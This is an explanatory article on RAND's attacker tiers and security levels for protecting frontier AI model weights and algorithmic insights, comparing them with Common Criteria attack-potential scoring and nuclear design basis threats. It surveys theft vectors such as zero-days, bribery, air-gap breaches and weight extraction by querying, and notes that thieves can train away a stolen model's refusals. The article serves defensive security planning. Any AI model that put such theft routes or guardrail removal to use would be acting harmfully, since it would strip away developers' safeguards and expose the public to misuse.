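# Attacker tiers in AI lab security: how budget, duration and insider access define them

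## What attacker tiers are and why AI laboratories use them

An attacker tier is a level on a scale that ranks attack operations by their people, skill, time, money, equipment and any prior access to the target. Security planners use such scales to state which attackers a system must withstand. The best-known scale for AI laboratories comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. Its five operational capacity tiers, numbered OC1 to OC5, range from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state operation with $1 billion and several years.

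### What there is to steal

The main target is the file that holds a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND focused on the weights because everything expensive about a model goes into them: the computing, the training data and the engineers' refinements. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. RAND put the cost of the computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can perhaps work out the architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, from the weights themselves.

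Those prices are from 2024 or earlier, but the argument depends more on the gap between them than on either number. The price per token slightly understates a thief's costs, because a model with terabytes of weights needs many specialised chips to run at all, though a thief can rent them.

A stolen copy also escapes the company's controls. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the lead author of the RAND study explained that a company cannot monitor how a copy running elsewhere is used, and that the thief can train away the model's refusals of dangerous requests. Nevo gave the example of Meta's Llama model. After its weights leaked in 2023, outsiders showed how easily such guardrails can be removed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that a user who tricks a model with clever prompts causes a temporary lapse, while someone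 with the weights can make a permanently unrestricted copy and pass it on. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half of his working time on protecting "that one file" containing the weights.

William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was too late to protect model weights, since people everywhere knew how to train models and plenty of weights were already public. RAND concedes that guarding a model's weights is pointless once the company has released them, and its study covers only models whose weights someone judges critical to protect. Falcon's objection is much weaker for a model that is well ahead of anything public. A stolen model might also lose its value if a better one appears within months. Nevo says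 this depends on the threat. In a race between countries, the theft loses some of its value with time, though it might still save the thief years. If the fear is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, the danger remains even after another company builds a better one.

Laboratories also hold algorithmic insights, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines as the new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick for running a finished model faster. For language models tested between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. Insights are held in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, and some are brief enough to say aloud. Experts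 at the workshop behind the study thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture used in most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Someone who steals an insight, such as a training recipe, still needs chips, data and capable engineers to use it. A thief without them can do little except sell it or close some narrow gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that improves a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had stolen the method before its publication would have gained no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Stolen weights are immediately useful to almost anyone who can pay for computing, while a stolen insight is useful over several generations of models, mostly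 to organisations that could already build them. The two assets therefore attract somewhat different thieves, which is one reason to describe attackers carefully.

### The parts of a theft

Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris a simple way a theft might happen. An attacker sends an employee a message that, when opened, runs the attacker's code on the employee's computer. From there the attacker moves to the company's servers, finds the weights and copies them to a place the attacker controls. Moving data out of its owner's systems in this way is called exfiltration.

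An attack vector is one way of getting closer to the asset. RAND listed 38 for model weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. A real operation usually combines several vectors, as the attacker in Nevo's example does.

The employee's email program should stop the message from running any code, but it fails if the attacker has a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. According to Nevo, researchers find zero-days in hundreds of products every day, but most report them privately to the vendor, so an attacker has to find a flaw before they do.

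An insider is a person with legitimate access who helps to steal the asset, either on their own initiative or because an outsider recruited, coerced or planted them. Insiders may not need to exploit a security flaw, because their login is valid. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still count any transfer to an unauthorised party as unauthorised, whatever access the person had.

### Secure against whom

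Nevo starts from the premise that no system is perfectly secure, but some are more secure than others. The more a company invests in protection, the more resources an attacker needs to get through, and the fewer organisations can manage it. On this view, calling a laboratory's weights "secure" means very little unless one specifies the attacker, and a tier is a short way to do that. Up-to-date software and good passwords, for example, may keep out a bored teenager but barely slow down an intelligence service.

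AI companies needed attacker tiers more than most because they had begun to promise stronger protection for more dangerous models. Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy" and OpenAI's "preparedness framework", both published in 2023, tie a company's precautions to what its models can do. Such policies need a way to measure protection, and RAND observed that companies often set their levels by naming the attackers to keep out, without yet having concrete plans for doing so. Companies also keep their defences and threat assessments largely private, for good reasons, so a regulator could not easily tell whether strong security at one laboratory meant the same as at another. If one security team misjudged the threat, people far outside the company might be harmed.

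RAND uses two scales that are easy to confuse because both run from 1 to 5. The operational capacity tier (OC1 to OC5) describes the attacker, and the security level (SL1 to SL5) describes the defence. A system at SL3 can likely stop an OC3 operation. If the attacker were a bicycle thief, the tier would depend on the thief's tools and time, and the security level would depend on which thieves the lock could stop. A better lock would raise the security level without changing any thief's tier.

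The claim is weaker for the highest level, SL5. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" all or most of its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most operations of the highest tier.

For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark listing the minimum protections it estimates a system needs. To build these lists, RAND asked experts how feasible each attack vector was for each tier. It then placed the protections against a vector at the lowest level whose matching tier could feasibly use it, and adjusted the lists after further rounds of expert comment. If RAND misjudged what a tier can do, the list of protections will reflect that error.

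A company can adopt a RAND security level without adopting the controls RAND lists for it. In Google DeepMind's safety framework, "security level N" means controls "generally aligned with RAND SL N", and a footnote explains that the company has RAND's goals and principles in mind, not the concrete measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls the qualifier vague, and it is, since a reader learns which attacker the company has in view but not what it will do about that attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes the name of the top level and the figures of the top tier from RAND but sets its own controls. A laboratory can also choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe one that might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, if it thinks attackers are more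 likely to go after the weights.

### Fixed levels or free choice

Many organisations manage security without any such levels. The Cybersecurity Framework of NIST (2024), the US standards agency, is a catalogue of desirable outcomes, such as finding attacks quickly and restoring systems afterwards. Each organisation selects the outcomes that suit its mission and its risks and writes them into a "Target Profile". NIST prescribes neither the outcomes nor the means. (The framework has "Tiers" of its own, but these rate how rigorously an organisation manages its risks and have nothing to do with attackers.)

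Other frameworks, such as ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, and FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic equipment, have fixed levels, usually because they cover a narrower kind of system. Fixed levels are convenient to cite. Thiergart and colleagues require at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between a laboratory's sites, and a supplier can look up what that means.

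RAND leans towards fixed levels because organisations that set their own requirements, with nothing to calibrate them against, can end up with "wildly different conceptions" of what keeps a given attacker out. RAND accepts this, and even sees some benefit in it, where a company is mostly responsible for its own economic well-being. It objects where a company's failure would harm society at large, as it thinks may be the case with advanced AI. The argument depends on that premise, so someone who expects a stolen model to cost its owner money but do little other harm has no particular reason to prefer fixed levels.

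Experience in other industries partly supports RAND. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health data. A security manager who worked under the detailed rules for handling classified information found them easier to follow because they left so little open to interpretation. Another expert complained that firms under such rules check off the requirements and assume they are safe. Detailed rules can also be a poor fit for some sites. Requiring a fence makes sense for a factory, but much less for a single university building that holds dangerous chemicals on an open campus. Flexible rules avoid that problem but need regulators who can judge each firm's plan and firms that can write one. Small health care providers, for example, struggled with the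 risk assessments their regime required.

Several of the seven regimes mixed different kinds of standard, and RAND's scheme does too. Its security levels are what Mitch and colleagues call outcome-based standards, which fix the result and leave the method open. The benchmark beside each level resembles a prescriptive standard, but following it is voluntary. RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework is more flexible, and they describe it as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It sets out what protection against a given tier would probably take, and the laboratory decides which insights to protect and against whom. The tiers themselves are fixed, and without them two laboratories' levels could not be compared.

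### How the scale developed

RAND's 2023 interim report on securing model weights listed about 40 attack vectors, according to VentureBeat. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) summarised a working version of the full report in May 2024 that already had five security levels. RAND published the full report that month and announced it on 30 May in its newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). The report drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies, and its final list had 38 vectors. A lightly revised edition followed in June.

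In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues issued a preliminary draft of a standard for the top level. On 20 July 2026 RAND extended the framework, which covered model weights, to algorithmic insights, after a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for insights, six of them new, including drawing an idea out of a researcher in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. They reprinted the 2024 definitions of the five tiers unchanged.

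## The case for a single scale of five tiers

Attackers differ in money, skill, staff and equipment, and some already have access to their target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), puts all of these differences on one scale of five tiers. It describes one imaginary operation for each tier, with figures for people, time and budget. A real operation falls within a tier if it is about as capable as the imaginary one, or less capable.

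| Tier and title | People and skill | Duration | Budget | Infrastructure already in place | Prior access to the target | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None | Many hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | None | Many individual professional hackers; capable groups making untargeted or low-priority attacks |
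| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None for outsiders; significant for insiders | World-renowned criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in various fields, such as hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Not specified | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
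| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades, plus the same state resources | Developed over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

### How to read the definitions

Each tier's figures are upper limits. By definition, a tier includes the capacities of all lower tiers, so a laboratory that plans for OC4 is also planning for the insiders in OC3.

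The scale ranks operations, and one organisation can run operations of several tiers. A capable hacking group that sends the same attack to thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation. If ten of its members spend months on a single company, the operation is OC3. States also vary the tier by target. According to Nevo and colleagues, the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but run OC5 operations only against the few targets they care about most. A laboratory worried about a particular state therefore also has to judge how much that state wants its model.

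The tier titles are only illustrations, and RAND's definitions override them. A criminal gang with a hundred specialists, $10 million and the protection of a friendly government would be running an OC4 operation, even though it isn't a leading institution.

The tiers also mark points on a continuum. The budget rises tenfold from the first tier to the second, then a hundredfold, tenfold and a hundredfold, and RAND does not suggest that real attackers cluster at those figures. An operation with 40 people and $3 million is too big for OC3 and well short of OC4. Readers are meant to pick the tier that fits best and adjust their defences where the attacker they have in mind differs from it.

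According to public figures cited by RAND, the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on them. An operation at the OC5 ceiling would cost more than all of North Korea's alleged spending, so even the strongest states plausibly attempt very few operations of that size.

### From interviews to scores

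RAND drew up the tiers in consultation with experts, then used them to organise everything else. The 32 people it interviewed were:

- 8 senior information security staff from frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff from those companies
- 6 government national security staff who specialise in information security
- 6 prominent experts from the security industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations
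- 2 specialists in insider threats

People at AI companies are well placed to say what a laboratory can tolerate. Fewer of the 32 were in a position to know what an intelligence service can do, and the upper tiers depend on that knowledge.

The next step was the list of attack vectors. For each suggestion, RAND looked for a real case in which the method had worked against a digital system. A vector with no public case could still make the list if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several testified that secret cases existed. The resulting 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

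| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking its encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Reconstructing weights from a model's answers |
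| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick in the car park |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with open-source code the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery |

RAND treats only the first four categories, which have 15 vectors in total, as ordinary digital security. The definitions of OC4 and OC5 therefore include people trained in human intelligence and physical operations as well as hackers.

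Experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each tier, from 1 to 5. RAND showed them draft scores, collected corrections and held workshops where they could argue about the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND discarded opinions that known cases contradicted. It describes each published score as a "center of mass" of opinion, which is looser than an average, because of how the experts responded. They agreed more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

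One weakness of this procedure is that it counts silence as assent. If nobody objected to a score, the experts may all have agreed with it, or the one person who would have spotted an error may not have looked at that row.

### What a score means

Each score stands for a range of probabilities that a single operation against one target will succeed. A score of 1 means up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND notes that if many operations of the same tier take place, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher.

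The target is an average technology company with SL1 protection, roughly what modern cloud services and standard security products provide. The exception is for vectors that attack a particular defence. For example, the score for getting into a network cut off from the internet assumes that the target has such a network, though few ordinary companies do.

It is less clear which attacker the score describes. According to the note under the table of scores, it is an "arbitrary" actor from the tier. According to the longer explanation, which the experts also received, it is the actor in the tier most capable of that attack. The second reading is probably right, and it matters most for OC3. That tier scores 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems, and the score may reflect an employee who can already enter the building, since a hacking gang on another continent cannot.

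RAND counts the use of a flaw as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Using the same flaw to run code on a random work laptop with no useful permissions does not count. A score is therefore not the chance of stealing the model. If a theft needs three independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, the whole theft would succeed about a third of the time. An attacker who can try another route whenever one fails would do better, but we can't calculate how much better from the scores.

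The estimate also includes the attacker's willingness to act. RAND asked for the chance that the weakness exists, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. A low score can mean that an attack is hard, or that it is easy but likely to end in arrest.

The scores assume a weakly defended company, so they are of little use for judging a strong one. Bribery scores 4 for OC3, but a laboratory that screens its staff and limits what each of them can access should resist bribery better than that score implies. Readers therefore cannot calculate from the table whether an SL3 system stops an OC3 operation. The claim that it does rests on the experts' judgement of the protections themselves.

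### Three attacks across the tiers

Three of the rows scored by Nevo and colleagues show how differently the tiers can matter.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Single zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, according to RAND. An OC1 operation cannot afford one, an OC2 operation could spend its entire budget on the cheapest, and an OC3 operation can buy one or look for its own. OC4 and OC5 both get the maximum score in this row, but they differ in access to zero-days at scale, where the five tiers score 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. RAND treats this as a separate vector because an attacker with 50 zero-days calls for a different defence from an attacker with two. A modest number of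 defensive layers, or monitoring that runs in software, may hold against two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can break the layers one after another and then the monitoring.

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, so an attacker has to carry malicious code into it, usually on a USB stick. RAND cites a review by the security company ESET that found 17 families of malware built to do this over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. Air-gapped networks also get connected to the outside by accident, and one expert told RAND that secret government networks which test for this record about 300 such connections a year. In this row, OC3 and OC4 both have a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, while OC5 has a 60 to 80 percent chance. For a laboratory that has isolated its weights, whether a state has made the model a top priority therefore matters much more than whether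 the attacker is a rich gang or an ordinary intelligence operation.

RAND's scores for an armed break-in rate the chance that it gets the attacker closer to a model's weights, and a score of 1 still allows a chance of up to one in five. The scores can look too low because criminals do carry out such raids. In RAND's example, robbers incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data centre and stole servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. But they were taking equipment worth thousands of dollars, not a model's weights. The scores also take account of the risk to the attacker. RAND points out that an organisation behind such a raid does not want its people caught, and that trained, well-equipped agents are easier to trace back to whoever sent them.

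A count over all 38 rows gives the overall pattern.

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that score above 1 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| Vectors that score 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 20 |

The largest step is at OC3, where 14 vectors open up and bribery and extortion rise from 1 to 4. The values in each row never fall as the tier rises, but this follows from the rule that each tier includes the ones below, so it isn't evidence that real attackers can be ranked so neatly.

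In its text, RAND says that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The table has nine. Eight of them open at OC4:

- planting backdoors in access control products
- extracting a model's weights by querying it
- side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a device's emissions, such as its sounds or power use
- evading electronic locks and cameras
- breaking into physically protected hardware
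- armed break-ins
- planting a job candidate
- using leverage over the organisation

The ninth is a military takeover of the building, which scores 1 even for OC4 and only 2 for OC5. RAND presumably left it out of its count. In the report's summary, RAND writes that "about a dozen" vectors are beyond non-state actors, which is even less exact. The difference is small, but a laboratory that uses the eight as its checklist for state attackers will miss this one.

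### From a score to a protection

RAND links the two scales with a cut-off. It treats an attack vector as feasible for a tier if it scores above 1, and protections against that vector start at the security level matching the lowest tier where it is feasible. Under this rule, protection against individual zero-days starts at SL2, protection of air-gapped networks at SL3, and protection against armed break-ins at SL4.

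The threshold is fairly cautious, since it requires protection against a vector with a 25 percent chance of success just as it does against one with a 75 percent chance. But it requires no protection at that level against a vector with a 15 percent chance.

Besides applying the rule, RAND considered how protections work together and where a system needs a second line of defence, so the scores do not always explain why a protection sits at a given level. Zero-days pass the threshold at OC2, but the defence that RAND expressly ties to them, independent layers of security, starts at SL3. Armed break-ins pass it at OC4, but armed guards appear only at SL5. SL4 requires guards on every route to the weights but does not say that they must be armed.

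### What the security levels require

At SL1, staff log in with a second factor such as a code sent by text message, devices receive updates within about two weeks, and the security team may be a single person. SL2 mostly requires doing the fundamentals thoroughly. The weights stay on servers, never on laptops, people who work with them need a physical security key, and an outside firm tests the defences. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

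From SL3 up, the defender has to assume the attacker has some unexpected advantage, such as a colleague's login or an unknown software flaw. Each level keeps the controls of the levels below it and adds its own.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent security layers | Two | Four | Eight |
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated devices | Setups physically separate from the outside world, with a few managed connections | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that cannot output the weights |
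| Limits on outgoing data | For users who run their own code on the weights, for example 1 percent of the weights' size a year | Enforced in hardware for all network connections together, for example 5 percent a year | No more than 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
| Guarding | At least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every path from public areas | Guards and digital systems on every route, so that no one or two people can get in unapproved | Several armed guards at all times, and nobody works with the system alone |

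RAND counts a layer as independent only if it would hold even after every other layer had failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test. RAND requires more layers against attackers who probably have more zero-days.

The limits on outgoing data depend on the weights being large. If the file is one terabyte and the limit is 5 percent a year, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 years to copy it. RAND warns against relying on that figure. A copy compressed to four bits per number still works fairly well, and even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous, so planners should assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. Under the same limit, a thief could then copy that part in two years. The SL5 limit looks surprisingly loose by comparison, at 50 gigabytes a month, or 600 a year. But several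 people have to approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and this review probably protects the weights more than the cap does.

The levels' staffing and access requirements differ just as much. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. The security team must have at least two dozen members or 5 percent of the organisation's staff, whichever is larger, including one with hands-on experience of state-grade attackers. At SL4 the team grows to about 100, including at least ten people with that experience, and can veto decisions about products and the workplace. Changes to the code that handles the weights are delayed, for example by 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a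 change overnight.

SL5 keeps the weights on an isolated network except when customers are using the model. Isolation alone would not be enough, since an OC5 operation is scored as having a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting into an air-gapped network. That score is for networks where USB sticks carry plenty of data, and SL5 allows hardly any such traffic, so the chance against SL5 should be lower. For models in use by customers, RAND recommends specialised devices that run the model but cannot release its weights, though it knew of none that existed. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and thought that developing and installing the missing measures might take about five years and require help from the national security community.

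### Why one scale

The main reason for a single scale is practical. A regulator needs to rank attackers, at least roughly, to write a requirement such as "secure against attackers up to this point". RAND argues that security requirements that rise with a model's abilities need some notion of increasingly capable attackers. If money, skill, staff, equipment and access were each ranked separately, it would often be impossible to say which of two attackers was stronger, for example if one had $1 million and no contacts and the other had $1,000 and a friend in the research team.

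A single scale also suits the way thefts happen. RAND observes that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, because different vectors can each lead to the weights. Excellent software does not help if an attacker can bribe a guard to open the door. It therefore makes sense to ask what an attacker of a given size could do by any route, and to have each level cover every route.

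Companies can also use the scale to decide what to work on first. RAND generally recommends that a laboratory put mature versions of one level's controls in place before it spends heavily on the next, since the cost and effort rise steeply with each level. The exception is a laboratory that must climb several levels within a few years, because it has to start early on whatever takes longest.

The scale's greatest strength may be that its assumptions are visible. Someone who thinks criminal gangs can get their own people hired at AI companies can raise that one score for OC3 from 1 to 2. The protections against planted candidates would then move from SL4 to SL3, and everyone could see why. A phrase like "sophisticated attackers" would probably hide the same disagreement.

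The scale has also been used for a different asset. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied algorithmic insights instead of weights, they kept the tiers but changed much of the method. Their experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce it, and the team converted the totals to a five-point scale. It then compared attackers' capabilities with the strength of the protections to find levels that were too weak or too strong. The experts thought attacks through open-source software were feasible even for OC1, whereas the 2024 table gives that tier a score of 1 for tampering with code that a company builds into its own. It is hard to say what caused the difference, because the asset, the experts and the way of asking had all changed, and two years had passed. But because the tiers were the same, both groups were judging the same hypothetical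 attacker, an amateur with $1,000 and a few days.

RAND concedes that simplifying attackers in this way has limits, and OC3, which groups gangs with insiders, is the clearest example. The scores also cover each attack vector separately. An attacker's skill in combining vectors, or in the parts of an operation that do not directly help obtain the weights, affects the security levels only through the experts' general advice.

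RAND also thinks it plausible that the scores are too low. Publicly known attacks are only a fraction of the total, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Attackers may also have methods that nobody else has thought of. By 1974, IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, and found that the US National Security Agency already knew it. The public learned of it only in the late 1980s. Estimates based on the price of an attack can also mislead, because a state that already owns the tools pays much less to use them again.

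Most of the analysis of states assumes a foreign government that steals in secret. Some laboratories are in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. RAND warns that these laboratories' weights will be significantly harder to protect than its discussion implies.

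## The case for describing attackers by several separate traits

On RAND's scale, money, people, skill and time rise together from one tier to the next. Real attackers are often strong in some of these and weak in others. An engineer about to leave a laboratory may know exactly where the weights are but have only a few hundred dollars, while a ransomware gang may have $1 million but lose interest after a week. On the rival view, planners should record each trait separately, because a defender told only that an attacker is "OC3" doesn't learn which of the attacker's strengths to worry about.

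AI companies' policies describe some attackers who fit different tiers on different traits. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. One of the developers, Magic, worried that its model might help "a talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" break critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing. By RAND's definitions, this attacker matches OC1 or OC2 in headcount but OC3 in time and budget.

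Specialists in other fields faced this problem long before AI labs did. Four of their schemes are still useful for comparison, although they were designed for smart cards, nuclear plants, military networks and sharing reports about hackers.

### Adding up points

Common Criteria is an international scheme under which independent evaluators certify the security of IT products. To decide whether a product resists a certain class of attacker, evaluators work out how much "attack potential" each attack would require. Under the scheme's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), they do this by adding up points for five factors.

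| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, from looking for the flaw to carrying out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, and 19 for anything longer |
| General technical expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several distinct fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted, such as papers shared under a confidentiality agreement 3; sensitive, known only to particular teams 7; critical, known to a few individuals 11 |
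| Window of opportunity, meaning how much access the attack needs | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy, under a day 1; moderate, under a month 4; difficult, a month or more 10; none, so the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

An attack that totals 0 to 9 points requires Basic potential, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. If a manufacturer says that a product resists attackers of High potential and an attack worth 21 points succeeds, the product fails.

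Suppose a laboratory runs its model on a sealed device that should never release the weights, and a thief wants to get them out. The attack takes an expert (6 points) seven weeks to develop (7). It requires design documents that a supplier holds under a confidentiality agreement (3), three days with the device (4) and specialised measuring tools (4). The total is 24 points, at the top of the High band.

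Now suppose that someone on the design team passes the thief documents that only the team may see. Knowledge of the target rises to 7 points, but a merely proficient thief (3) could now finish within two weeks (2) and need the device for less than a day (1), with the same tools (4). The total is 17 points, which is only Moderate. Scoring each trait separately shows how much the inside help changed the total and which traits it affected, while a single tier number doesn't.

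An evaluator who adds up the table mechanically will also overrate the difficulty for insiders, the people best placed to carry out the attack. The 7 points for sensitive knowledge reflect how hard it is for an outsider to obtain. The team member already has it, so if that person were the thief, the remaining effort would come to 10 points.

Adding the factors makes sense only if one can make up for another. Under the methodology they can, to varying degrees. For example, expertise or equipment can take the place of time. This counts somewhat against the idea that attackers' traits vary independently, since money can buy both equipment and experts. But the substitution is imperfect, and attackers with the same total can differ in ways that matter to the defender. If both have unlimited access and use only public information, a layman who needs four months with ordinary equipment and an expert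 who needs a day with bespoke equipment each score 13 points. Replacing the device's secret keys every month would probably stop the layman but not the expert.

Common Criteria has two partial remedies. Whoever writes a product's security requirements can specify individual factors, such as expert attackers with specialised equipment, instead of relying on a total. The window of opportunity can also rule out an attack. For example, an attack that takes two weeks to find a key will fail if the key changes every week, however skilled the attacker is.

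The point values are rough. The methodology describes them as "not mathematically proven", and evaluators are expected to adjust them for different technologies. Its own worked example is hard to reproduce. An attacker guesses a numerical code of at least four digits at a terminal that allows about one attempt a minute. There are 5,026 possible four-digit codes, so the attacker needs about 42 hours on average. The example gives this attack 1 point, for a layman with easy access. By the table it should get at least 2, one for taking more than a day and one for the access. The example also places 1 point below Basic, though the Basic band starts at zero. This attack is easy by either score, but two evaluators could plausibly disagree about a harder one.

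The methodology assigns no points for motive. It distinguishes three things people mean by the word: how likely an attack is, how much the asset is worth to the attacker, and how much skill and money the attacker is willing to commit. It concludes that, except at the extremes, one can't derive the probability of an attack from motivation. RAND, by contrast, included the attacker's willingness to act in its feasibility scores.

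For smart cards, evaluators use a version that scores finding an attack separately from using it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, compared the two versions in a set of slides. In the smart card version, time earns up to 6 points for finding an attack and up to 10 for using it. The split is useful because an attack that took months to discover may take an hour to repeat. GlobalPlatform also notes that multi-part attacks are "not really considered", which is a serious gap for a laboratory because stealing weights usually involves several steps. According to Common Criteria, several flaws that are each hard to exploit alone may together deserve a lower rating.

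The scheme is still developing. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the latest edition of the methodology as an international standard, makes the annex on assessing vulnerabilities binding. In the 2022 Common Criteria text it was only guidance. The committee responsible is also drafting an attack potential table for image recognition by deep learning, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026). It is also studying how to evaluate things that don't fit the idea of a product on the customer's premises, including cloud services and AI. A laboratory fits that idea badly too because, unlike a product such as a smart card, it has staff who can be bribed.

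### One adversary in detail

Nuclear regulators describe a single adversary in detail, called the design basis threat, and require every plant to be able to defeat it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says the design basis threat has been part of US rules since 1979, and it requires plants to defend against it "with high assurance".

The US rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, covers a single group attacking at one entrance, several groups at several entrances, and individuals attacking separately. The attackers are well trained, "willing to kill or be killed", and know enough to find the equipment that matters. They have help from a knowledgeable insider, who may passively supply information or actively help by switching off alarms, opening doors or joining the fighting. They carry automatic weapons with silencers. The reprint on the legal site FindLaw also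 lists explosives, incapacitating agents, land and water vehicles, and, as a separate item, "an internal threat".

The public rule describes what the attackers can do and what help they have, without giving a headcount or a budget. A plant's designers can work directly from this description. For example, if attackers may arrive by boat, the plant needs a barrier on the water.

The clearest difference from RAND is the treatment of insiders. A nuclear plant has to assume that the attackers already have inside help, whereas OC3's outsiders start with no access and have to win over an insider first. This harsher test forces the plant to plan for outsiders and insiders working together, such as an assault that begins just after an insider has disabled the alarm.

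A fixed description of an attacker can go out of date. In the 1990s, American nuclear plants had to plan for a team of three with one passive insider, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. After the attacks of September 2001, this looked far too small. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise the threat and consider twelve factors. According to the NRC, these included suicide attacks, several coordinated teams with many members, and help from several employees at once. The magazine concluded that security had improved since 2001, but that it wasn't clear whether it was good enough.

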